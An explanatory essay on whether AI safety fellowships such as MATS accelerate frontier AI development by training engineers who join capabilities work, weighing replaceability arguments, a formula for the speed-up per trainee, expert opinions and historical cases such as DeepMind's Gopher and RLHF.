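# Would AI labs hire someone else anyway? Replaceability and the training of safety-minded engineers

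## What safety programmes do and why they might speed up AI development

AI safety programmes are fellowships, courses and bootcamps that train people to reduce the risks from artificial intelligence. Many participants learn to run experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these systems hire people with much the same skills, so people who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether the programmes also speed up AI development. Defenders say the companies would have hired someone else anyway. Critics answer that progress depends on a small number of people who are hard to replace.

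### Frontier labs and the two kinds of work

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. This requires big clusters of specialised chips and staff who know how to use them.

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or cheaper to train. A 2023 career review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours listed better model architectures, better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training), reduced-precision arithmetic and improved hardware as clear cases. Safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to reduce the risks from AI systems. It includes interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a model;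 evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour; and AI control, which covers safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its operators.

One of these definitions depends on a project's effect and the other on its aim, so a single project can meet both. 80,000 Hours called the distinction "extremely fuzzy". Work that makes an existing language model behave as its developers intend also makes it more useful, so it could count as capabilities work, though according to the review much of it probably adds no danger. Frontier labs employ people to do both kinds of work. Someone can join a safety team at Anthropic without joining the effort to build stronger models, although their results may still help that effort.

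### What a programme offers

Safety programmes range from online courses, such as those of BlueDot Impact, to full-time research fellowships. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg compared the projects offered by four fellowships: SPAR, Pivotal, AI Safety Camp and MATS. MATS, which Stanford students started and whose initials once stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars, is a good example of what a trainee gets.

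The MATS cohort for winter 2027 runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, provides up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, and covers housing, meals and travel. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and non-profits such as Redwood Research. Fellows can apply to stay on for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of those who apply succeed.

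Getting into MATS takes several months. According to the programme, applicants sit a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance on the experimental research track take one or two further assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors then review the applications to their projects, often with interviews and work tests, and rank the people they want. Applicants do not need previous machine learning experience.

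MATS fellows normally work 40 hours a week on a research project and meet a mentor for at least an hour a week. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a group whose mentors came from Anthropic. Researchers pitched projects at the start, fellows had about a week to try some out, and from the second week each fellow worked under the person who had proposed their project. According to the page, fellows from this group often find long-term safety research posts at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI. AI labs therefore provide some of the mentors and later hire some of the fellows. By the time fellows leave MATS, they have passed a demanding selection process and worked for weeks under a possible future colleague, which presumably makes them easier for a lab to hire, for safety or other work.

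MATS has grown quickly. Its *Summer 2022* page gives 31 fellows and 7 mentors for the first full-scale cohort, and its *Summer 2026* page gives 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS reported 446 fellows over four years in its call for applications for summer 2026, and 631 alumni in its call for winter 2027 a few months later.

Philanthropy pays for most of this. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It has a team for what it calls capacity building, which means increasing the number of talented people who work to prevent global catastrophes, now mostly those that AI might cause. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by team member Bergal, reports that the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. That sum covers conferences, career advice and university groups as well as training. MATS received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, up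 from about $6.2 million in 2024, going by the entries on its *Financial Transparency* page. About $20 million of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving and the allied foundation Good Ventures. The frontier labs' gifts are small by comparison and come in kind. The largest on MATS's list is access to OpenAI's products, worth an estimated $120,000, in March 2026.

Bergal calls the funders' reasoning the multiplier effect. A person with a little time to spare can probably achieve more by bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of that friend's career than by spending the same time on safety research. But the multiplier is just as large if the friend spends that career making models more powerful.

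### From training to faster progress

The worry is that a safety programme trains someone who then does capabilities work they would not otherwise have done, that this leaves a frontier lab with more or better staff than it would have had, and that AI advances faster as a result. Here, "capabilities spillover" means capabilities work that happens because a safety programme trained someone.

Programme organisers know the objection well. In 2023 MATS replied to several criticisms of efforts to expand the field, including the claim that such efforts encourage "talent that ends up furthering capabilities", and called the concerns real and important. As precautions, MATS said it advertised mainly through AI safety channels, selected people motivated to reduce catastrophic risk, and paid significantly less than its median participant could earn in an industry internship. It also argued that most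 participants would have worked in AI or machine learning anyway, since the typical one was already a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Machine learning is a wide field, and a doctoral student who would have spent a career on medical imaging adds something to a frontier lab by moving there. The programme's effect depends on where the person would have worked without it. Neel Nanda, one of the people Bergal asked about their careers, had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street. Contact with the AI safety community and a year of internships led Nanda to Anthropic instead. Nanda worked on interpretability there, so the case does not count as spillover by the definition above, but it shows that recruitment into AI safety can bring a frontier lab someone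 who was heading for another industry.

People disagree about whether faster progress would be bad. In 2023, the best guess of 80,000 Hours was that advancing capabilities is probably harmful overall, because it gives society less time to prepare for dangerous systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, which Jack Clark of Anthropic reprinted, warns that capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time".

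The same 80,000 Hours review set out several respectable arguments on the other side. If the more cautious labs move fast, reckless competitors have less chance to enter the field. And if research stalls while the supply of computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could draw on the spare hardware, making the most dangerous period go by faster, an effect known as a hardware overhang. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* goes further, arguing that someone who believes today's language models are a safer route to superhuman AI than the alternatives can rationally help them reach it first.

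People who disagree about whether faster AI progress is good can still agree on how much of it a training programme causes. The size of this effect matters to whether the programme is worth running, because any harm has to be weighed against the safety work its graduates do. In 2023, MATS judged that one additional median MATS participant working on safety was worth five to ten additional median capabilities researchers. That ratio is useful only if we also know how much capabilities work the programme adds.

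### Replaceability and the surgeon

The claim that labs would have hired someone else anyway is an argument about replaceability, the degree to which the next candidate would have done a job equally well. 80,000 Hours popularised the idea in its early writing, using it to make people more modest about the good they do. The standard example, repeated in its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had not taken the job, someone else probably would have, and most of those patients would still have lived. The surgeon's true impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual).

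Jeff Kaufman (2012), in *Replaceability*, gave figures for a similar case. A surgeon who does two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from the age of 25 to 70, performs about 4,000. If she tires of the job and retires at 47, her colleagues work somewhat harder for a while, the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the roughly 2,000 people she would have saved.

80,000 Hours' early post *Just what is making a difference*, which the organisation has since marked as out of date, drew a strong conclusion from such examples. It argued that competition for ethical careers is fierce, that the runner-up for a job is likely to be nearly as good as the winner, and that most people would therefore make "almost zero" difference by taking one. The organisation also used the argument as a partial defence of jobs that might do harm, and safety programmes are defended in the same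 way: if someone else would do the damage anyway, the person who takes the job adds little to it.

In the 2015 article 80,000 Hours withdrew the strong version and apologised for having presented a misleadingly simple view. The argument shows that a person's true impact is smaller than their direct impact, the article says, but not how much smaller, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. It gave three reasons for doubt. An employer who loses a candidate may find nobody else at the same salary and leave the post empty. The person who got the job was presumably the best applicant, perhaps by a wide margin. And whoever misses out on the job goes to work somewhere else, with further effects there. (The article added a moral objection, that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so. That bears on whether a person may take a job at a lab, and leaves the size of the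 effect where it was.)

### A formula for the size of the effect

The four steps of the chain and the first two of these doubts fit into one expression:

Proportional speed-up per trainee = c × [q − (1 − j)q′] × s / L

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | The change in the chance that the trainee does capabilities work at a frontier lab, comparing what happens with the programme to what would have happened without it |
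| q | The trainee's productivity in that work, where an average frontier researcher counts as 1 |
| q′ | The productivity of the next candidate, the person whom the lab would have hired had the trainee not been available |
| j | Net added jobs: the expected number of extra filled posts across all frontier labs when one more qualified person seeks one, usually between 0 and 1 |
| s | The elasticity of progress to research labour: the percentage by which progress speeds up when research labour grows by one per cent |
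| L | The total research workforce of the frontier labs, in units of one average worker |

The bracket is the labour that frontier labs gain, on average, when the trainee takes a job at one of them. Since j usually lies between 0 and 1, it can be read as the chance that the trainee's arrival adds a post. If it does, the labs have everyone they would have had anyway plus one more person, and they gain q. If it does not, which has a chance of 1 − j, the trainee takes the place of someone of quality q′ and the labs gain only the difference, q − q′. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives

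j × q + (1 − j) × (q − q′) = q − (1 − j)q′

Dividing by L expresses this gain as a share of the whole frontier workforce. Multiplying that share by s gives the change in the speed of progress, which is accurate enough as long as one person is a small part of L. The factor c then scales the result down, because most programmes change only the odds that someone ends up in such a job. This factor can also be negative. By this estimate, a fellowship that draws a future capabilities researcher into safety work slows progress.

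If the trainee and the next candidate are equally good, the bracket equals jq, so it depends on whether the lab grows. If no post is added, it is zero, as in the case of the surgeon with a perfect substitute. If a post is certain to be added, the bracket equals q, regardless of the next candidate's quality. If the number of posts is fixed, it equals q − q′, so a lab that picks the weaker of two candidates is worse off than if it had hired the other.

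The formula makes two simplifications that could matter. It treats q as given, so it leaves out people who would have joined a lab anyway but whom a fellowship made better at the job or ready for it a year sooner. It also assumes that the displaced candidate doesn't work at any frontier lab. That candidate may instead join a rival lab and displace someone weaker still, in which case the labs together gain somewhat more than the bracketed term implies.

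Defenders of the programmes think that j is close to zero and q′ is close to q, so even a large c would have little effect. Critics think that q′ is well below q, at least for the few people on whom progress depends most.

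## The case that labs would hire someone else anyway

Defenders of safety programmes make two claims about a graduate who ends up in capabilities work. The first is that the lab would have filled the post with somebody about as good. The second is that so many people already work on AI, with so much money behind them, that one more hardly changes the pace. If both claims hold, the graduate's effect is smaller than either claim alone would suggest. For example, if a graduate makes up one five-hundredth of the relevant workforce, and four times out of five only takes the place of an equally good candidate, the labs gain one part in 2,500 on average.

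The strongest version of the substitution claim starts from how labs hire. Managers decide how many researchers and engineers to hire based on their budget and computing power. They recruit doctoral students, software engineers, physicists and staff from rival firms, and high pay attracts many more applicants than there are posts. A fellowship adds a few dozen people to this pool, and without them the lab would hire others who are nearly as good. Defenders of the claim can add that safety programmes choose people who worry about AI, so their graduates are less likely than equally able engineers to want a capabilities job.

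John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety in the last quarter of 2025. According to the resulting report, frontier labs separate safety research from the engineering that builds its results into their products. For the engineering, they rely heavily on their own staff, who already know the company's systems and have years of industry experience. A lab that fills these posts from within has little need to recruit engineers from fellowships. However, the interviews were about safety staff and don't directly show how labs recruit for capabilities work.

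### Two anonymous experts on the effect of one more person

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* makes the size claim most fully. It is a collection of short statements from October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, on whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it thought well informed, and 11 answered. The *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (10 − 16 Oct 22′)* (2022) lists the collection with ten answers. It counts two as mostly in favour of taking such jobs, four as saying it depends on the case, and four as opposed, one of them strongly. The arguments it lists in favour are largely those of Expert 8 and Expert 10.

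Expert 8 sees a lot of value in people who worry about AI risk doing work that looks like capabilities research, if they have other good reasons to do it. Expert 8 thinks the line between safety and capabilities work is too fuzzy to guide most decisions, and that future safety insights will probably come from fields now considered capabilities. Expert 8 also thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing norms inside AI organisations and in machine learning at large. Capabilities work already attracts billions of dollars and will attract more, so a few extra people worried about risk would not speed it up much.

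Expert 8 estimated the effect of adding one researcher, starting from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000. If progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers, a year's worth of progress would then arrive about an hour and a half early.

Expert 8 added two qualifications. The first is a belief that reaching advanced AI somewhat sooner did not, at the time of writing, reduce safety much compared with the benefit of being better placed when the critical period comes. The second is that the reasoning does not apply to big actors such as major labs or funders. This exception matters here because a training programme is more like a funder than a single job-seeker. MATS alone has 631 alumni. If a tenth of them had gone into capabilities work, and none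 would have done so otherwise, Expert 8's method would give 63/6,000, or about one per cent, which is nearly four days for every year of progress.

Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, all else being equal, but thinks that people in effective altruism, the movement from which many safety programmes grew, worry about it too much. Expert 10 says the marginal effect of an engineer or researcher is "usually small", and thinks a person can easily outweigh it by helping the organisation do better safety research and gain influence, and by building their own skills and contacts. The expert also advises people in these jobs to watch what their company does, speak up when they are uncomfortable, and avoid financial or psychological situations that would make it hard to leave.

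The benefits Expert 10 described depend on an employee who still cares about the risk after some years at the lab. Expert 4, who also answered 80,000 Hours, was less sure that this concern would last. Someone might join OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, make friends among the researchers there, and come to think the danger is overblown without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. In the May 2024 revision of *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, 80,000 Hours wrote that events of the previous year had made it more concerned about such jobs, though it still thinks some people should take them.

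### Testing the 1/6,000 figure

Expert 8's calculation leaves out substitution, so it adds one person to the field and displaces nobody. In the formula for the proportional speed-up, it sets c, s and the bracketed term to 1, and L to 6,000.

The conference figure is plausible. Synced (2021) reported that NeurIPS accepted 2,344 of 9,122 submitted papers that year, so 6,000 authors would be two or three per accepted paper. But the whole conference is too broad a measure of the relevant workforce. Expert 6, another respondent, distinguishes work on plausible bottlenecks to human-level AI, especially work that makes it more efficient to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, from the rest of machine learning. Most academic research is in the second group. If only a tenth of the authors worked on the bottlenecks, one extra person there would be 1/600 of the workforce. Counting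 everyone at the conference therefore understates the effect, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The count also omits some lab engineers who publish little, which overstates the effect by a smaller amount.

Ignoring displacement overstates the effect, whatever the size of the workforce. The calculation also assumes that one per cent more researchers produce one per cent more progress. They probably produce less, because researchers share limited computing power and often work on the same problems.

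Expert 8 uses an average contribution, but research output tends to be very uneven, with a few people far above the rest. The estimate would therefore be too high for a typical recruit and too low for an exceptional one. Expert 9 believes that the best researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". If so, an average is a poor guide to the contributions of the people whose choices matter most.

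The table combines these corrections. Apart from Expert 8's own figures, the numbers are only illustrations, and c is 1 throughout.

| Assumptions | Speed-up from one person | Time gained per year of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 8's sum: 6,000 researchers, nobody displaced | 1/6,000 | 1.5 hours |
| Only 600 researchers do relevant work | 1/600 | 15 hours |
| 600 researchers; one hire in five adds a post and the others replace an equal; s = 0.5 | 1/6,000 | 1.5 hours |
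| The same, but the person hired is five times as productive as the next candidate, who is average | about 1/290 | 31 hours |

With 600 researchers, some displacement and diminishing returns, the errors happen to cancel and Expert 8's answer doesn't change. If the person hired is then assumed to be five times as productive as the next candidate, the effect becomes 21 times as large, even though the field is no smaller. So anyone who dismisses the worry because the field is large must also believe that these graduates are fairly ordinary by the labs' standards.

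Even if the 1/6,000 figure is correct, it is a weak defence by itself. One person's contribution to safety is also a small share of a large problem, so the tiny harm has to be weighed against a benefit that may also be tiny.

### MATS's comparison of safety and capabilities researchers

MATS attempted that comparison in its 2023 reply to critics, *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023). Kidd gave a further reason to think that most participants would have worked in AI anyway, which is that mentors generally choose technically strong people already involved in the field. MATS described the rest as outliers. To select for concern about risk, it required applicants to engage seriously with difficult questions about AI safety and to know the material of an introductory course on it. Both requirements would discourage someone who only wanted a way into a lab.

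Participants' later answers to MATS are partly consistent with this. MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done that season without the programme, and let them choose several answers. About 24% chose unmentored research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. But the question covered only one winter, and plans for a few months are a poor guide to where someone would have spent a career.

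Selecting strong people who already work in machine learning lowers c, because the programme changes fewer careers, but it has the drawback of raising q, because any graduate who moves into capabilities work will probably be good at it. A fellowship also offers access to scientists at frontier labs, which could appeal to ambitious applicants who care little about risk and have a reason to exaggerate their concern.

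MATS thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five median capabilities researchers, and argued that if one did, the other participants would still do far more for safety. It gave two reasons for its ratio of 5 to 10. First, it said most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation", so one more of them barely affects the systems that might be dangerous. Second, safety research is a young field with more easy discoveries left to make, so an extra researcher is more likely to find something useful.

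These reasons may well be sound, but the ratio is a judgement, and MATS published no data or calculation to support it. The remark about image generation applies to the median researcher across all of machine learning. A fellow who has worked for months on language models, perhaps with a mentor from the lab that built them, is much more likely than most researchers to work on the models that matter. If that person contributes ten times as much to frontier progress as the median capabilities researcher, the ratio falls to between 0.5 and 1. The advantage from having easy problems left to solve should also shrink as the safety field grows, unless new models create problems as fast as researchers solve them.

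The ratio also depends on how bad it is for AI to arrive sooner. Expert 8, who thinks a little acceleration does little harm, would presumably set the ratio high. Expert 3 believes the main effect of capabilities work in present conditions is to "hasten the destruction of everything", and would have reason to set it much lower.

MATS's conclusion could still hold at a far lower ratio, however, if few graduates go into capabilities work. In a cohort of 120, for example, 80 people might go into safety work, 10 into capabilities work and 30 into something else. The programme would then do more good than harm unless one capabilities researcher does over eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. With that split, MATS could defend the programme with a ratio of one to one instead of 5 to 10.

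That calculation gives every graduate full credit or blame for the job they took. A defender who discounts the ten capabilities jobs by arguing that the labs would have filled them anyway has to consider whether the same is true of the eighty safety jobs.

### The same argument applied to safety posts

80,000 Hours noticed this symmetry in 2015, when it warned against two misuses of the replaceability argument. Someone considering a harmful job might ignore the harm on the grounds that another person would take the job, and someone considering a job at an effective non-profit might ignore the good for the same reason. Anyone who rejects this reasoning in one case needs a reason to accept it in the other.

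The objection to safety programmes is that a successful placement may add nothing to the field. A placement expands or improves safety research only if the graduate would not have got the job without the programme and nobody equally good would have filled it. If someone equally good would have, the programme has changed only who does the work. Programmes often report how many of their alumni work in AI safety, but that count doesn't distinguish additional researchers from people who took the place of someone just as good.

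The bracket in the formula also applies to safety posts, with values of j, q and q′ for safety employers. Suppose that, both in safety and at the labs, one placement in five adds a post and the rest fill posts that equally good candidates would have taken. The 80 safety placements then add 16 researchers to safety work, and the 10 capabilities placements add 2 to capabilities work. The ratio is still eight to one, so applying replaceability equally to both sides does not by itself make a good programme harmful. But the programme becomes much worse value, because donors pay the same amount for a fifth of the effect.

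The outcome is more serious if safety posts are the more replaceable kind. Perhaps rich labs take on almost everyone who is good enough, so that eight in ten of their hires add a post, while safety organisations are so short of supervisors that only one placement in ten does. The 80 safety placements would then add 8 safety researchers, and the 10 capabilities placements would add 8 capabilities researchers. The result depends on how far each employer's headcount responds to the supply of candidates, which may differ between a non-profit and a frontier lab.

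### Whether safety posts are harder to fill

Defenders reply that many engineers would gladly work on frontier models for the pay or the interesting problems, but fewer want to spend their careers reducing the risks. Motivation matters more in safety research because researchers often have to choose their own problems, and nobody can easily check whether a result has made a catastrophe less likely. A skilled person who is indifferent to the danger may drift towards work that mainly improves the product. The next candidate for a safety post could therefore be much worse than the person hired, even if the two have equal technical ability.

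A candidate motivated by AI risk who misses out on one safety post will probably look for another or start something new, so the field may keep both that candidate and the person hired. In its reply to critics, MATS pointed to three alumni who had founded teams or organisations, including Apollo Research, that could employ others. By creating posts, such a founder may add more than one researcher to the field.

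A further reply is that safety teams set a high bar for hiring. If an employer uses threshold hiring, it takes everyone who meets a standard instead of filling a fixed number of posts, and would sooner leave a post empty than hire someone below the standard. A graduate who meets it then displaces nobody, so j is close to 1 and the field gains all of the graduate's work, no matter who was next in line.

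In Teichman's interviews, organisations confirmed to MATS that they had become extremely selective and wanted people who could work with little supervision and contribute straight away. They relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who had. Fellowships provide this evidence, so an employer may hire someone it would otherwise have thought too risky. The report synthesises impressions from interviews, and MATS itself runs a fellowship, so the finding that fellowships are useful deserves some caution.

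The reason for the high bar weakens the reply, though. According to the interviewees, a senior researcher can supervise only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even when there is money to hire more. If twice as many good juniors apply, the organisation still cannot supervise twice as many, so it raises the bar and hires about the same number. For junior researchers, this is much the same as a fixed number of posts. Some of the larger organisations also had headcount limits that stopped them growing even where they had room for more people, and at those a new hire more plainly takes someone else's place.

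The supply of juniors is large. People who follow these programmes expect research fellowships to produce between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, in a field that had only a few fellowships some years ago. The projection relies partly on data from before 2025, and it includes policy fellowships, so not all of these people want technical posts. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, which suggests that there is no general shortage of people who want to do this work, although wanting a fellowship is weaker evidence of motivation than spending years on the problem.

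Senior people are much scarcer. Employers struggle to find research project managers, experienced operations staff, and researchers who can set a direction and supervise others. Organisers who work with these employers say that research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, whereas some openings for programme managers and other generalists attract hundreds of applications but only five or fewer from people who meet the basic requirements.

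The replies to the symmetry objection are therefore strong for some graduates and weak for others. Someone who can supervise three juniors lets the field absorb people it otherwise could not, so j may exceed 1 for that person. A newly trained researcher who needs supervision competes with many others of similar ability for a limited number of places, so q′ is close to q and j is close to zero. Defenders assign these same values to capabilities posts at frontier labs. Most fellowships train people at this junior level, so counting placements probably overstates their benefit by a lot, unless their graduates soon become supervisors or founders.

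Juniors' position may get worse. Teichman's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of the routine work of running experiments. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can open up entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

A surplus of junior safety researchers can also add to capabilities spillover. Fellows who don't find a safety post still know how to run experiments on language models, and a lab may offer them work outside safety. In 2023 MATS counted alumni who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more work relevant to alignment, or gained skills that later got them hired for it. Some will return to alignment that way, but others will stay in the jobs they found. If a programme trains more juniors than safety organisations can supervise, more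 of its graduates will probably face that choice.

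## The case that frontier progress depends on a few people who are hard to replace

Some critics think the comparison with the surgeon is wrong for frontier AI. A member of the team at Lightcone, the non-profit that runs the forum LessWrong, argued that few people push the frontier forward, and that for roles at that level the best available candidate is often far better than the second best. The commenter said that people who worry about AI but do capabilities work anyway are therefore badly mistaken to assume that an equally able and less worried researcher would otherwise have the job.

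Expert 9, a respondent to 80,000 Hours, makes much the same case, describing AI as a small field with an "extreme concentration of talent". Expert 9 concludes that a very talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work has twice the impact, because the choice speeds up safety and slows down capabilities. But if the lab hires somebody just as good for the capabilities job, the choice only speeds up safety.

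In 2023 another critic applied the argument to recruitment, writing to 80,000 Hours to object that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, including IT support, product management and general software engineering. The critic suggested that engineers who joined the labs this way might be much more skilled than the people the labs would otherwise have hired. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer at OpenAI, but kept most of the others and still thought lab jobs were right for some of its readers.

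Some defenders of lab jobs, like the critic, expect the next candidate to be less skilled. They also expect that person to be less concerned about safety, and they give this as a reason to take the job. The critic would rather the labs had the less talented staff. So a low q′ can support either side, depending on whether the good a safety-minded employee does inside a lab outweighs the extra progress their skill brings.

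### What the argument needs

The critics' argument combines three claims: top researchers are rare, safety programmes attract or produce them, and a lab's next choice is much worse. Any of these could be true without the others.

Even if a few researchers achieve far more than the rest, they are hard to replace only if the difference comes from them rather than from their jobs. A researcher who runs the largest experiments will have impressive results partly because of the computing power, which a replacement would also have had. Expert 1 says that people in some senior roles do a great deal to advance capabilities, for example by raising money for a lab or publicising its results in a way that creates hype. Much of that influence comes with the position.

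Even exceptional people can have replaceable ideas, because several groups often get close to a discovery at the same time. Expert 6 notes that some capabilities work has little effect because others are doing something very similar. Expert 11 imagines the opposite case, a stroke of genius that would bring human-level AI six months closer, and thinks revealing it to an employer would probably be harmful. Someone with such an insight would be nearly irreplaceable for half a year, but very few people ever have one.

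The claim about the next choice is stronger than it first appears, at least for the best people. Imagine a lab with 100 research posts, whose best researcher produces ten times as much as its weakest. If the best researcher had never applied, the second best could not have filled the gap without leaving another, since that person already works there. After some promotions the lab would have had one more opening near the bottom and given it to the 101st candidate. It would have lost the difference between ten and roughly one, even if its two best researchers were almost equally good. (This assumes that individual outputs add up. If the star's main contribution was one good decision that the runner-up would also have made, the loss is smaller.)

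By the same reasoning, an ordinary recruit is easy to replace. Someone who only just clears the hiring bar is almost as able as the person just below it, so q − q′ is close to zero however brilliant the lab's best people are. A skewed distribution of talent therefore makes a few people very hard to replace without making most others any less replaceable.

The case therefore depends mostly on the claim about safety programmes. Suppose that 100 people do capabilities work because of a programme, that the number of posts is fixed, and that 99 of those people take the place of someone equally good. The last is 50 times as productive as the next candidate. The labs gain the equivalent of 49 researchers, or about half a researcher per placement, all from one person. A survey of typical graduates would probably miss this. If the programme never changes the career of anyone so exceptional, the spillover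 in this example is zero.

The labs might well have found such people anyway, which would make c small where q is large. But very able people also have attractive options outside AI. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly went to Jane Street. Neither the Lightcone commenter nor Expert 9 offers evidence on how often a programme changes whether such people end up at a lab.

### Safety researchers who advanced the frontier

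The labs' history is better evidence that people worried about AI can be hard to replace. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, describes in *What just happened?* (2026) how researchers motivated by safety helped create today's language models at both companies and at Anthropic.

The clearest case is DeepMind's move into large language models. According to Ngo, DeepMind paid relatively little attention to OpenAI's first two GPT models, partly because its senior scientists favoured other routes to advanced AI. Then Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, arrived from OpenAI. Irving knew, but could not say openly, that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He argued that language was more promising than DeepMind's leaders believed. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving later led the development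 of Sparrow, a chatbot that Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models.

Another good engineer would probably have been a poor substitute for Irving at that moment, because they would have lacked the same inside knowledge and would not have made the same case. It is less clear how long the advantage lasted. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it for long. Irving's move may have saved DeepMind some months, but it is hard to argue that it saved several years. Even Ngo, who is sharply critical of the safety community's role in this, rejects the idea that only OpenAI could have produced language models, because computing power was steadily getting cheaper.

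A second example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano, Irving, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei worked on this method as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. ChatGPT drew on this work and on WebGPT, a web-browsing model that several safety-minded researchers helped build.

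Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. Ngo doubts this and cites the InstructGPT comparison, but as Beth Barnes pointed out to him, that comparison probably favours InstructGPT because OpenAI had trained the model on its raters' preferences. The comparison also concerns the value of the technique, not how replaceable its developers were. Even if ChatGPT needed human feedback to succeed, somebody else might have developed the method a little later.

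Two accounts give some direct evidence of what happens when safety researchers withhold an idea. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became widely known. The technique improves a model's answers by having it write out its reasoning. Janus did not publicise it widely, apparently out of concern about speeding up AI. In the discussion under Ngo's essay, a member of another research group recalled a retreat in early 2023 where the group realised that language models lacked the room to think that people get from pen and paper. The group did not publish the idea and went back to theoretical work.

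In both examples, people outside the labs noticed important ideas early, but their silence caused little delay because others developed the ideas anyway. Janus's silence delayed chain-of-thought prompting by at most a year or so, and probably much less, because it did not stop others from looking. Restraint also hurt the retreat's participants. Their group had trouble keeping people and raising money, and it might have become larger and better known if it had pursued those ideas.

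Safety researchers were scarce in those years partly because of their beliefs. Ngo recalls that DeepMind's team for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking) was short of research scientists because few wanted to work on the subject. The people who took the idea seriously came disproportionately from the circles that worried about it. Labs in 2026 can easily find engineers who think powerful AI is possible, so a graduate now needs exceptional skill to be as hard to replace as some early recruits were for their beliefs alone.

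### When many people refuse at once

The replaceability argument is about one person at a time. People who are each easy to replace may be much harder to replace as a group, because a lab that loses many of them has to hire from further down its list of candidates.

A simple example shows how fast the effect can grow. Suppose frontier labs have a fixed 1,000 research posts, filled by equally productive people, and a waiting list on which each candidate is slightly worse than the one before. The first would produce 0.1% less than a current researcher, the second 0.2% less, and so on. If one researcher refuses to work there, the labs lose a thousandth of a researcher. If 200 refuse, the labs lose

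0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 researchers

or about 2% of their output. Each refusal then costs the labs a tenth of a researcher on average, about a hundred times as much as a single refusal would.

The usual reply is that the safety community is too small to matter beside the whole AI workforce. The example partly supports this. If only 20 people refuse, the labs together lose the equivalent of a fifth of one researcher, because the loss rises roughly with the square of the number who refuse. The loss is even smaller if the list of good candidates is longer. If quality fell ten times more slowly down the list, the labs would lose the equivalent of only two researchers even if 200 people refused.

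But the number of people who could refuse is not obviously tiny, since at least 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, and many signatories may do work unrelated to training models. Still, concern about the speed of AI development extends well beyond people who have done a fellowship, and a refusal that included many senior researchers would hurt the labs more than the example suggests.

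Sometimes the next candidate also belongs to the safety community. Ngo expects that the people who launched ChatGPT in 2022 told themselves that someone else would do it if they didn't. The main rivals who might have done it were also researchers nominally motivated by safety, who justified their own work the same way. Each group could be right that it was replaceable, given what the others were about to do, even though the groups were not replaceable collectively. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure".

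Ngo's remedy is for people to choose as if they were deciding for many others as well. Colleagues may copy the decision or find it easier to make the same one, and people who reason alike will often reach the same conclusion independently. He adds that it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it. But the others may not follow. Someone who resigns expecting 200 people to do the same but turns out to be alone has given up a position inside the lab for an effect equivalent to a thousandth of a researcher.

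A training programme can make better use of this reasoning than an individual can, because each of its choices affects a whole cohort. It can advise fellows against capabilities jobs, choose mentors from outside the labs, or decline to promote lab vacancies.

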